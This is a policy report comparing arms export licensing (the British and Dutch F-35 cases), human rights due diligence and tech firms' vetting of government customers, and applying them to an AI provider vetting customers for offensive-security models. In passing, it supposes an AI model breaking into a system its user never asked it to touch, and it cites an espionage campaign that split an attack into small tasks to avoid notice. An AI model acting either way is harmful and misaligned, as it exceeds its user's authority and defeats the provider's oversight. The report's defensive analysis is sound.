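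They lost at first, but in February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ruled in their favour. It found that the minister had failed to apply the clear risk test. The court then applied the test itself and ordered the exports to Israel to stop. The judges could do this because the obligations in the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU's Common Position form part of Dutch law. The minister then excluded Israel from the licence while the government appealed.

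The Dutch government (2024) told parliament that, because of the ruling, it could not simply resume deliveries of the parts to help Israel defend itself against attack. But it noted that the judges had left room for a new licence with conditions if a war broke out between Israel and other countries or armed groups in the region.

The Dutch Supreme Court partly disagreed with the Court of Appeal. Its *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025) explains that judges must show great restraint on security and foreign policy, and that the Court of Appeal should have told the minister to apply the test instead of applying it itself. The Supreme Court gave him six weeks to do so and said the claimants could bring the result back to court. Michiel Servaes, the director of Oxfam Novib, was disappointed not to have won on every point but thought the reassessment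 could "only have one outcome" (WorldECR, 2025).

The Supreme Court also ruled that a minister doesn't have to reassess a licence when circumstances change, but must apply the mandatory criteria if he does. According to Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025), the court's own independent adviser had taken the stricter view that new information about a clear risk obliges the state to reassess. The court's ruling gives ministers an awkward incentive to leave old licences alone, because reassessing one may force them to stop exports that could otherwise continue.

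The Dutch government (2025) told parliament that, because of the ruling, its reassessment could no longer take into account wider foreign policy interests, which it had considered in 2023. A ceasefire began in Gaza a week after the judgment. The government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament that November, said that one month was too short to judge whether the ceasefire would last. The government kept Israel excluded and promised to review the decision within six months. In mid-May 2026, it kept the exclusion again and promised another review within six months.

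The claimants celebrated the order, and PAX's *Crucial victory* says that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since 12 February 2024. But the order doesn't cover parts that the Netherlands sends to other countries. When a member of parliament asked whether those countries should also stop passing the parts on to Israel, the Dutch government said no.

The practical results in the two countries are therefore more alike than the judgments are. Both countries block shipments that they know are going to Israel, and both still supply an international programme that serves it. Their legal positions differ much more, because a British minister can announce an exception to the criteria and let exports continue, whereas a Dutch minister who finds a clear risk has to stop the export.

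### Do abusive governments receive fewer arms?

Lawsuits tend to concern the most controversial buyers, so they can't show whether the criteria affect exports in general. Researchers study this by comparing exports to many countries over many years. *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) examined arms sales by the United States, Britain, France and Germany after the Cold War. Using statistical models to account for other influences on arms sales, it found that countries that abused human rights or lacked democracy generally did not receive fewer weapons than others, although all four exporters claimed to take human rights and democracy into account.

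Their data end before the EU made its criteria binding in 2008 and before the Arms Trade Treaty existed. The method could also miss sales that the criteria blocked. Governments that abuse their citizens are often fighting rebels or neighbours, so they may want more weapons than peaceful countries do. Even if export criteria blocked some sales, these governments might still receive as many weapons as others. Totals also don't distinguish between types of weapons. An exporter that sells a repressive government air defence radar but refuses to sell it riot vehicles may be applying the criteria correctly.

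In *Dangerous Trade* (2015), Jennifer Erickson combines statistics with interviews in five exporting countries and concludes that the large exporting democracies accepted common standards mainly to protect their international reputations. This helps explain why a government might agree to strict criteria without changing what it sells. But Erickson also found that scandals at home can improve compliance, because voters and the press notice when a government breaks its own rules.

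The treaty has probably changed little for established exporters. Of the 58 governments whose reports Vestner read, only nine said they had changed their rules after joining or planned to. Many of the others, notably in Europe, believed they already complied. The treaty mattered more in countries that had no specific law on arms transfers. It also doesn't bind some of the biggest exporters. Beijer calculates that eight of the 25 largest, including the United States and Russia, had not joined by 2021, and that these eight accounted for 62% of the world's exports of major arms in 2016–20.

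### Does risk assessment restrain sales or excuse them?

Anna Stavrianakis, a professor of international relations at the University of Sussex, argues that risk assessment mostly helps governments sell weapons. In *Requiem for Risk* (2020), an article on British arms exports, she contends that officials use doubt and ignorance to justify sales. A government that hasn't established whether a customer committed war crimes can say the risk is unclear and approve the next sale. It can then point critics to its rigorous procedure, which makes a political choice look technical.

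The Yemen case fits this account well. For years the government described its controls as robust, while its officials did not try to determine whether the coalition had broken the law. When a court made them decide, they found violations but classified them in a way that allowed sales to resume. The F-35 exception also supports part of the argument, since by the government's own reasoning no finding about Israel's conduct could have changed the decision.

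But the British risk assessment did more than justify decisions that ministers had already made. If that had been its only purpose, officials would have had every reason to find the risk from Israel unclear. Instead, they found a clear risk, which led to the suspension of other licences and forced the business secretary to announce that he was departing from his own criteria. Without written criteria, he could have continued the exports without explanation.

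Written criteria also give courts and parliaments rules to enforce. The Dutch claimants won because the minister had applied the wrong test, which a court could establish without expertise in air warfare. Dutch members of parliament also used the rules. The Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2023), the lower house's record of written questions, shows that one of them asked about the F-35 deliveries in November 2023, and that two weeks later ministers released two internal documents on their decision not to intervene.

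The Dutch government has since become stricter about other exports to Israel. In April 2025 it stopped allowing some types of low-risk transaction under general licences, saying this would let it assess them "per transaction". Later that year members of parliament questioned ministers about a news report that the government had cancelled naval deliveries to Israel over the risk of undesirable end use (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2025). Britain suspended two open licences for Israel in 2025.

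Stavrianakis is probably right that the criteria seldom stop a sale that a government badly wants to make. They work better on sales the government cares less about, and they make important exceptions visible. The effect of that visibility depends on whether anyone outside the government can act on it. British courts can require a minister to consider the evidence, while Dutch courts can also require the decision to follow from it.

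### The same pressures on an AI provider

An AI provider has at least as much reason as the British government to avoid finding out what a customer has done, because an investigation takes time and may lose it the sale. The 2019 Yemen ruling suggests that, at a minimum, a reviewer must reach a conclusion about any credible reports of past misuse before predicting what the applicant will do next. Anthropic's published requirements for Red Team Access don't clearly include this step.

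Many applicants already use the provider's ordinary models, so the provider may have a record of their conduct that an arms exporter would lack. The reviewer would still have to decide what counts as a pattern. Suppose a testing firm has triggered five safety flags in a year, each for a different kind of request and with a reasonable explanation. A reviewer who considers the flags one at a time will probably dismiss them all as isolated incidents. A provider could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how many flags, over what period, require someone to review the whole account.

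Case-by-case review can also miss the total size of a buyer's purchases. If a buyer orders 20 vehicles three times, each order may look modest to an officer who doesn't add them up. A government may approve a general licence once and then not review it for years, as the Dutch did with the F-35 licence between 2016 and 2023. Approval for an AI access tier works more like a general licence, since a single review covers every request that follows. To notice an attack split into small tasks, as in the Claude Code espionage campaign, a provider has to examine a customer's requests together, and sometimes those of several related customers.

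Commercial and political interests are harder to deal with because a provider can't remove them, but it can keep the risk assessment separate from the decision, as Britain did with the F-35. The foreign secretary found a clear risk, the defence secretary argued for an exception, and the business secretary granted it, so outsiders can see that the exception didn't depend on playing down the risk. In a company, the safety staff could record their finding before the sales team tells them what the contract is worth, and anyone who overruled them would have to give the reason in writing.

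Britain found it hard to cut off one customer's supply of spares because it had joined a programme with a shared pool that couldn't separate that customer from the rest. An AI provider that sells access through another company's product may have the same difficulty if it can't identify individual users, because it would have to either tolerate one abuser or disconnect everyone. It is much easier to require a separate identifier for each user before signing the contract than after thousands of honest customers depend on the product.

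## Human rights due diligence on customers: the procedure and its measured results

Human rights due diligence lasts as long as a company does business with a customer, whereas an arms licensing office makes most of its decisions before the goods leave the country. It also gives the company options besides approving or refusing a sale. Most companies do it voluntarily, if at all. Most of the evidence concerns the factories, farms and mines that supply companies, so researchers know much less about how well companies check their customers.

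### How the procedure works

The United Nations' Guiding Principles describe a cycle that a company repeats. Suppose a provider lets 300 organisations use a model that writes exploits. The provider would:

1. identify how those organisations, or anyone who gets hold of their access, might harm people;
2. rank the harms by severity if it can't deal with all of them at once;
3. act on the findings, for instance by refusing some applicants or restricting some features;
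4. track whether these measures work, partly by asking the people at risk;
5. communicate what it has done in enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets economic standards, adapted this cycle for AI companies in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The voluntary guidance suggests that companies set criteria for spotting high-risk sales, investigate those sales before approving them, and let the rest through without much delay. A company can add these checks to the ones it already makes for export controls and sanctions.

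In this procedure, "risk" means risk to people, society and the environment, not to the provider. For example, a tester who uses the model to find a former partner's address has done serious harm even if the provider loses no customers and gets no bad press.

Severity has three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is how hard it would be to restore those people to their earlier situation. The table applies them to three invented cases.

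| Misuse of the model | Scale | Scope | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves with a stolen login encrypt a hospital's records | Grave: patients miss urgent treatment | Thousands of people | The records, perhaps, but not the missed treatment |
| A tester breaks into a former partner's phone to find her | Grave: he may attack her | One person | Not if he injures her |
| A testing firm steals a rival's customer list | Moderate: lost business and privacy | Hundreds of people | Largely, through compensation |

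The hospital attack clearly comes first. The stalking case should probably come second, although it affects only one person, because an injury would be worse and more permanent than lost business. A provider that ranked harms only by the number of victims would rank the stalking case too low.

The OECD guidance tells companies to consider likelihood as well as severity when ranking risks, but doesn't explain how to compare a rare disaster with a common, smaller harm. It says a company should monitor both risks and respond first to the one it "considers most significant at that time". Two providers could therefore both follow the guidance and choose different priorities.

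A provider's small size doesn't exempt it from due diligence. The commentary in Shift's *Pillar 2*, an online edition of the Principles' chapter on companies, says that small firms may have simpler procedures, but that those whose activities can do severe harm need measures proportionate to that harm.

Companies are also supposed to consult the people they might harm. This is difficult for a provider of security tools, because nobody knows in advance whose server or phone a dishonest customer will attack. The OECD allows a company to consult independent experts and civil society groups instead. A provider could ask hospital security staff, press freedom groups and domestic abuse charities which misuses worry them most. Their answers might reveal gaps in providers' published criteria, such as the absence of any question about violence against women.

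The guidance gives less help with the first step, identifying the harms. It collects examples of high-risk uses from other frameworks, including weapons development and predictive policing, but leaves each company to decide which risks matter to it. The OECD says it avoided a fixed list so that the guidance would not go out of date. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the campaign group OECD Watch, calls the failure to identify AI's many human and environmental risks "a serious gap", though it considers the guidance useful.

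### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company must do about a harm depends on how it was involved. A company causes a harm if its own actions are enough to bring it about. It contributes if it causes the harm together with others, or if it substantially helps or encourages someone else to cause it. It is directly linked if it hasn't contributed, but a business partner causes a harm connected to the company's products, services or operations.

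| Relation to the harm | Invented example | What the Principles expect |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | The provider leaks applicants' passport scans | Stop, prevent a repeat and put right the damage |
| Contributes | The provider gives offensive tools to a firm it knows has hacked journalists, and the firm does it again | Stop contributing, use leverage over the firm and help put right the damage |
| Directly linked | The provider checks a firm carefully and finds nothing wrong, but the firm hacks a journalist | Use leverage over the firm; no duty to repair the damage, though the provider may help |

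The boundary between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters most to an AI provider, because only a contributor is expected to help the victims. The OECD gives the example of a company selling software that monitors workers by reading their messages and flagging signs of discontent. One buyer, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting, uses it to identify and dismiss employees who are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm because the software was likely to be abused, lacked adequate safeguards and was sold to a buyer with a bad record.

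In a second version, a university gets the same software for a study of productivity but also secretly monitors its own employees. The seller has not substantially facilitated this abuse, because the stated purpose was harmless and nothing about the university suggested a high risk. The product and the type of abuse are much the same in both versions, but they differ in what the seller could have foreseen from the buyer's record and stated purpose, which customer vetting is supposed to examine.

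The OECD warns that a company linked to a harm may come to contribute to it over time if it knows about the harm and does nothing. Suppose a provider's monitoring flags a testing firm for attacking a newspaper's server. At first the provider is only linked to the attack. If it leaves the flag unread for three months while the firm attacks four more newspapers, the provider would struggle to argue that it was still only linked to the harm.

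The scenarios assume that a person working for the customer chooses to do harm. They fit less well if a model working with little supervision breaks into a system that its user never asked it to touch. The provider would then be much closer to causing the harm, because its product went beyond the customer's instructions.

### Using leverage, and when to give up on a customer

A seller usually has the most leverage over a customer before a sale, when the customer still wants something. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*, the 2023 revision of the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies calls for measures "prior to and at the point of sale". Sellers can, for example, write conditions into the contract or make future orders depend on the customer's good conduct.

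The OECD's AI guidance suggests withholding services that the product needs after a sale, such as updates, customer support or servers. A customer that bought software outright may be able to manage without these. A provider of hosted access controls the servers, so it keeps nearly all its leverage until the relationship ends.

The provider in the newspaper example could suspend the firm's access to exploit tools, demand to see the written permission for each test, and raise the matter with the firm's directors. If one employee had acted alone, it could restore access once the firm had removed that person and tightened its controls. The OECD generally prefers such steps to ending the relationship, as long as there is a realistic prospect of improvement. Before ending the relationship, a company should consider who else would suffer. For example, if a hospital group lost its security tools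 because of one dishonest employee, its patients' records would be less safe.

This preference for staying makes sense for a supplier that can install fire exits or pay overdue wages, but little sense for a ransomware gang posing as a testing firm, which has no legitimate business to improve. The guidance allows a company to leave immediately if the harm is severe enough or if it doesn't think mitigation is feasible, so a provider that discovers such a gang can end its access without first offering an improvement plan.

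Leverage also depends on the customer's alternatives. A customer that can get an equally good model elsewhere has little reason to accept intrusive questions. The OECD recommends that companies combine their leverage, for instance through an industry association, but they must comply with competition law when they do.

### Why companies check suppliers more than customers

A seller who makes demands of a customer risks losing the sale, and the salesperson risks losing a commission, whereas a buyer can enforce demands such as factory inspections by threatening to end the supplier's contract. The OECD therefore suggests training sales staff to recognise dangerous end uses and rewarding them for responsible conduct as well as revenue.

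BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels*, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise paid for, explains that technology companies often sell through partners who distribute, integrate and resell their products. The original company may not know who the final customer is or what that customer does. A provider that offers its model through a cloud company or inside someone else's software has the same problem.

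A general-purpose product also has more possible uses than anyone can assess. A shirt manufacturer can list the main dangers in a sewing factory, but a hospital, a bank and a secret police force may all use the same AI model. In December 2020, B-Tech, the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) project on technology companies, published two papers on this problem. *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* recommends using the Principles to decide where to focus when large numbers of institutions and individuals can use a product almost anywhere. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* covers how to respond to those risks.

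International standards have become more explicit about customers. The 2023 OECD Guidelines say due diligence covers those who buy, license or use a company's products, and any misuse the company could have foreseen. They also say a company can contribute to harm done by individual consumers, which matters for AI providers because many of their users are individuals. But these standards remain voluntary, and legislators have been much less willing to make companies responsible for their customers.

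### How far the EU's law reaches

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes due diligence compulsory for EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. It also covers non-EU companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU. Both groups must meet these thresholds for two years in a row before the directive applies. The original thresholds for EU companies were 1,000 employees and €450 million.

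The EU postponed the first deadlines in April 2025 and raised the thresholds in February 2026. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the revised rules into national law, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I package published in OJ* (2026). The Business and Human Rights Centre calls the changes a "massive rollback" but still considers the directive a landmark for corporate accountability.

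A large American AI provider could fall within the directive because of its European sales, but it would probably not have to check what its customers do with its models. The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". This chain includes everything on the supply side, from raw materials to product design, but after that only partners that distribute, transport or store the product for the company, not customers who use it. The 2024 text already contained this limit, so the amendments, which reduced the number of companies covered, did not remove an earlier duty to check customers.

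Coverage of export-controlled goods is narrower still. Suppose a German company makes phone-interception equipment that needs an export licence, and sends it through a distributor in another country to a police force. The company's chain of activities includes the distributor's work only until the government authorises the export, and at no point includes the police force's use of the equipment.

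The exemption spares companies from repeating a check that a government has already done. But governments sometimes approve exports despite a clear risk, as Britain did with F-35 parts, and they rarely check what happens after delivery. Once an export is licensed, the directive doesn't require the manufacturer to address either problem.

A claimant might argue that granting access to an obviously abusive customer is part of a provider's own operations and therefore still covered by the directive. Courts haven't settled this. The careful definition of the chain counts against the argument, because it suggests that legislators meant to exclude customers' use of products. It is also unclear whether a cloud company that offers a hosted model is "distributing" a product in the directive's sense.

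Even for the partners it covers, the directive makes suspension a last resort. A company must first try measures such as contractual promises and verify that its partner keeps them. It doesn't have to suspend the relationship if doing so would cause manifestly more severe harm than the problem. If it continues the relationship, it must keep monitoring the risk and periodically reconsider its decision.

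The directive largely prevents member states from setting different general rules on several of the main duties, but it lets them regulate particular products and services more strictly, so a country could still require AI providers to check their customers.

### What surveys and benchmarks have found

The European Commission published a study of due diligence in 2020, before it proposed the directive. Of the 334 businesses that answered its survey, 37% said they carried out due diligence covering all human rights and environmental harms, and about another third said they did so only in certain areas. The businesses chose whether to take part and described their own conduct, so the true figures were probably lower.

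The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* is more demanding. It scores about 100 companies in farming and food, clothing, mining and energy, electronics manufacturing, and car making. In earlier rounds, researchers drafted an assessment from each company's disclosures, let the company comment and submit more evidence, and then settled the score (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2024).

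In the latest round, 80% of companies improved on their previous result. The oil company Eni came first with 94.4 points out of 100, followed by the sportswear maker Puma with 92.7. Mining and energy companies met 64% of the requirements on average, food and agriculture companies 58%, and car makers only 44%, though they had improved most.

| What companies do | Share in the latest round |
|---|---|
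| Put human rights requirements in supplier contracts | 87% |
| Have the board review human rights strategy | 75% (47% in the previous round) |
| Commit to responsible purchasing practices | 39% |
| Disclose the names and locations of significant suppliers | 24% |
| Assess how their business model and strategy relate to human rights risks | 10% |

Earlier results were much worse. In the benchmark's fifth round, 82% of companies scored below 30 points and 36% scored zero on every due diligence indicator, according to Business Fights Poverty. The Alliance has changed its methodology over the years, so the difference between old and new scores only roughly measures progress.

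A broader assessment suggests that the benchmark's 100 companies are not typical. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *WBA 2026 Benchmark Hub*, which includes an assessment of 2,000 influential companies, reports that fewer than 10% of companies assess human rights risks in their supply chains. It also reports that 38% of major technology companies publish ethical principles for AI, but none disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments. Some may do good assessments privately, but outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that do none.

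These figures have large limitations as evidence about customer vetting. The benchmark covers companies' own operations and supply chains, so a company could score well without asking what its customers do. It also measures policies, procedures and disclosures, so a high score doesn't show that fewer workers were injured or fewer villagers lost their land.

### Is due diligence a paper exercise?

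The strongest support for this charge is the gap between what companies require of suppliers and what they change in their own practices. Nearly nine in ten include human rights terms in their supplier contracts, but fewer than four in ten commit to purchasing practices that would help suppliers comply. A clothing company can require a factory to limit overtime and then place a late order at a price that makes overtime unavoidable. The contract protects the company if the press finds out about the overtime, but it does little for the workers.

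An AI provider could make the same mistake. It could require customers to supervise their staff closely, then sell those customers so many accounts so quickly that close supervision is impossible. It could also ban misuse in its contracts without hiring enough people to read the warnings from its own monitoring.

The scores give some grounds for a more favourable view. Eni and Puma scored only 50.0 and 33.3 for policy commitments but 100.0 and 95.0 for due diligence, so a company can't reach the top of the benchmark with promises alone. But the due diligence scores depend largely on what companies disclose about their procedures, and a well-documented procedure may fail.

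Defenders of due diligence argue that most companies have never been legally required to do it, and that companies do more when the law requires it. France passed its law in 2017, Norway's took effect in 2022 and Germany's in 2023. World Benchmarking Alliance's *80% of companies fail on human rights due diligence* reports that companies based in countries with a human rights law score almost 60% higher on average than companies based elsewhere. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* gives more recent averages for the due diligence part of the benchmark, with American companies scoring 34.1 out of 100 and companies from Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Germany and France scoring 51.8.

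These comparisons are consistent with the defenders' argument but can't prove it. Countries where companies already take human rights seriously may find it easier to pass such laws. The American and European companies may also work in different industries, and industry alone can make a difference of 20 points. Britain, which is in the higher-scoring group, requires companies to report on modern slavery but has no general due diligence law like France's. The Alliance's human rights expert, Xiaoying Guo, attributes the European lead to changing expectations and only "possibly" to stricter regulation.

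The laws may also improve companies' paperwork without changing much else. In December 2023 a Paris court ruled that the French postal company La Poste had described its risks too vaguely in its due diligence plan, and ordered it to write a more precise one. The court declined to order the specific protective measures a trade union had asked for. A better list of risks should help La Poste choose where to act, but the ruling didn't ensure that it would.

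To find out whether due diligence reduces harm, researchers would have to count injuries, unpaid wages or unlawful arrests, using figures that the companies don't control. They could use the EU directive to do this, by comparing the suppliers of companies just above its size threshold with the suppliers of companies just below it, before and after the law takes effect. If injuries fell only among the first group, the law would be the likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect because few companies are that large, and many suppliers sell to companies on both sides of the threshold.

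The economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised trial with 84 Bangladeshi clothing factories, in which multinational buyers enforced a local law on worker safety committees at a randomly chosen group of their suppliers. Factories in this group complied better with the law, and their committees became slightly more effective. The gains came mainly from factories that were already well managed. In badly managed ones, the committees didn't improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Pressure from buyers can therefore change how a factory operates, but it may achieve nothing at the factories that most need to improve.

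An AI provider could run a similar trial on its customers for less money than a clothing company could run one on its suppliers. It could randomly select half of its newly approved testing firms and ask them, several times a year, for the written permission for a particular test. It would compare confirmed misuse between the selected firms and the rest. The trial would need many firms, because serious misuse is probably rare. The provider would also have to monitor both groups equally closely, since reviewers who watched the selected firms more closely would find more misuse there even if the extra checks had prevented some.

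## Technology companies that vetted government customers

NSO Group, Cellebrite, Sandvine, Microsoft and Cisco all sold technology to governments that outsiders later accused of using it against civilians. Most of these companies had written rules about who could buy their products and for what purpose, so their records are more relevant to customer vetting than the supply chain studies are.

### NSO Group's scoring system for spyware buyers

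The Israeli company NSO licenses Pegasus, spyware that lets a government read the data on a target's phone. It sells Pegasus only to state agencies, and Israel's defence ministry must license each export. NSO adopted a human rights policy in 2019 and a due diligence procedure in 2020, both modelled on the UN Guiding Principles.

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* describes how the company vets customers. Compliance staff combine published indices of human rights, corruption and the rule of law into a country score between 1 and 100. In 2021 NSO raised the minimum score for doing business from 20 to 25. Staff also grade the proposed deal by the product, the type of agency and the length of the licence. The country score and the grade together set a risk level, which determines how much further NSO investigates. It may interview the buyer, commission a local legal opinion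 or hire an outside investigator.

The general counsel then confirms the risk level, and a three-person committee decides whether to approve the sale. Its members are the chief executive, the general counsel and the executive in charge of client business, whose division brought in the sale. A board committee can veto the riskier sales, but only one of its five members was an independent director.

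NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) had already published figures on refusals and terminations, so outsiders can compare the two.

| | 2021 figures | 2023 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 in 40 countries | 56 in 31 countries |
| Countries NSO won't sell to | Over 55 | 58 |
| Sales turned down over human rights | Over $300 million to date | About 10% of new opportunities since 2021, worth over $80 million a year |
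| Customers cut off | Five since 2016 after misuse investigations, and five more over human rights concerns | Six suspended or terminated in two years |
| Estimated revenue lost by cutting them off | Over $100 million | $57 million |

NSO says the refused deals made up about 35% of the value of all applications. If both percentages cover the same applications, the average refused deal was worth almost five times as much as the average of the others. A company that only wanted to look careful would more likely have refused small deals. But NSO doesn't name the buyers it refused or cut off, so outsiders can't check the figures.

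In 2021 NSO calculated that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. This figure is weak evidence of how common misuse was, because Pegasus is designed to stay hidden, so most people it has spied on have no reason to make an allegation.

### Pegasus after the sale

Less than three weeks after NSO published its 2021 figures, a group of news organisations and Amnesty International released the Pegasus Project. They had obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as of interest. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus, or of attempts to install it, on 37. Journalists and activists were among the targets. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its customers' targets, but the traces on the phones were evidence of targeting even if that was true.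 The US government put NSO on a trade blacklist that November.

Abuses continued under the revised procedure. According to The Record, Amnesty found in February 2025 that two journalists in Serbia had been targeted with Pegasus, its third such finding about Serbian civil society in two years.

NSO has long argued that it can't see what its customers do. It said in 2021 that it "has no visibility into its usage", and it blamed the same limitation for its difficulties with monitoring in 2023. But Pegasus keeps a log of each operator's activities that the customer can't alter, and NSO can read the log during an investigation if the customer agrees. NSO may suspend a customer that refuses to cooperate, and it can shut down a customer's whole system remotely.

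NSO needs a reason to suspect someone before it starts an investigation, and it acknowledged that the vast majority of recent allegations came from outside the company, including from the media and human rights groups. From 2021 through 2023, it received 39 reports and opened 19 investigations. NSO credited its compliance work for a fall in reports, but the fall could also mean that fewer victims had discovered the spyware.

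A lawsuit cast doubt on the argument that only customers operate Pegasus. WhatsApp sued NSO over a May 2019 attack on about 1,400 phones. In December 2024 a US judge ruled that NSO had broken federal and state hacking laws as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the ruling, the judge found that NSO itself had installed the spyware and extracted the data.

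In 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $167.3 million in punitive damages against NSO. The judge later cut this to $4 million but permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (CyberScoop, *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). The final judgment, including compensation, was $4,447,190 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025). That is less than a tenth of the revenue NSO said it had lost by cutting off six customers.

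NSO has appealed the finding of liability, the ban and the damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). In June 2026, WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, told the court that NSO had begun violating the ban almost immediately, and asked for escalating fines until NSO complied (The Wire, 2026).

NSO now publishes less about its vetting. Its January 2026 transparency report, released while the company was trying to enter the American market, no longer included the numbers of customers that NSO had rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*).

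### Cellebrite and the Serbian police

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells tools that unlock phones and copy their contents. Unlike Pegasus, these tools generally require the police to have the phone in hand. Cellebrite says it considers a buyer's human rights record, has an ethics committee to advise it, and licenses its products only for lawful use.

In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's tools on journalists and activists. One journalist, Slaviša Milanov, had left his phone at a police station's reception during what looked like a routine traffic stop. Amnesty found signs that someone had unlocked it with Cellebrite's product and then installed NoviSpy, a Serbian-made spyware program. Cellebrite replied that its tools don't install spyware, and promised to investigate whether its customer had broken the licence terms.

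Serbia was not an obvious customer to refuse, since it was a candidate for EU membership and Amnesty found that its police had received Cellebrite equipment through an aid project that Norway funded and a UN agency managed. A vetting system based mainly on country scores may approve such a customer because the score covers the whole country, not the conduct of one police unit.

On 25 February 2025, about ten weeks after Amnesty's report, Cellebrite announced that it had stopped the relevant Serbian customers from using its products. Three days later, Amnesty published another case, in which police had used Cellebrite's tools on a student protester's phone on 25 December, nine days after the original report. Cellebrite might have prevented this by suspending the customer while it investigated, but that would also have taken the tools away from officers investigating ordinary crimes before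 the company knew whether the allegations were true.

### Sandvine in Belarus and Egypt

Sandvine, a Canadian company now called AppLogic Networks, made equipment that inspects and manages internet traffic. The equipment can keep video calls running smoothly for a network operator or block news websites for a government. Sandvine said an ethics committee reviewed sales for the risk of misuse.

In March 2018 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that network operators in Turkey and Egypt appeared to be using Sandvine's devices to redirect people to malicious or unwanted software and to block political and news sites. Its researchers had matched the altered traffic to a device they had bought second-hand. Sandvine disputed the findings and kept doing business in Egypt.

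Sandvine acted much faster in Belarus than in Egypt. Belarusian authorities disrupted the internet during the disputed presidential election of August 2020, and Bloomberg reported that they had used Sandvine's equipment. Sandvine cancelled the contract about five weeks after the election. The Belarusian shutdown was major international news, while the evidence from Egypt was technical and easier for the company to dispute.

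In 2023 the Citizen Lab linked Sandvine's equipment to an attempt to install spyware on the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian politician who planned to run for president. The US Commerce Department blacklisted Sandvine in February 2024 for supplying technology that Egypt's government used for mass web monitoring and censorship. The listing cut the company off from most American technology.

That September, Sandvine announced that it would serve only democracies. It said it had left 32 countries and was leaving another 24. The Commerce Department removed it from the blacklist in October, eight months after adding it. The researchers' evidence had been public for six years by then. Losing its American suppliers seems to have changed the company's sales policy when that evidence alone had not.

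### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sells software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's standard terms ban using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

According to SecurityWeek, the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Microsoft reviewed documents, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms. But it admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on cloud services run by other companies.

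On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The journalists had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained internal Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though it may not all have belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

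How much Microsoft knew about the surveillance is disputed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the head of Unit 8200 in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate area within Azure. Microsoft expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from the partnership over five years. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed the purpose, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Microsoft replied that it had never known about the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

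Microsoft began a second review on 15 August with the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records, but did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to read their content in this kind of investigation. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that these records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. He announced that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI subscriptions. He also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself because of its privacy commitments.

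Microsoft therefore acted 50 days after publication, which is quick by the standards of the other cases. By then, Unit 8200 appears to have already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the story, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A senior Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off was not harming military operations. The source had a reason to play down the loss, but the reported plan to move to another supplier makes the claim believable.

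The second review probably succeeded where the first had failed because the Guardian had named a unit, a type of data and a country for Microsoft to investigate. Many of the relevant business records must have existed in May, but a reviewer asking whether anyone had used Azure to harm people in Gaza would have had to search the records of an enormous commercial relationship.

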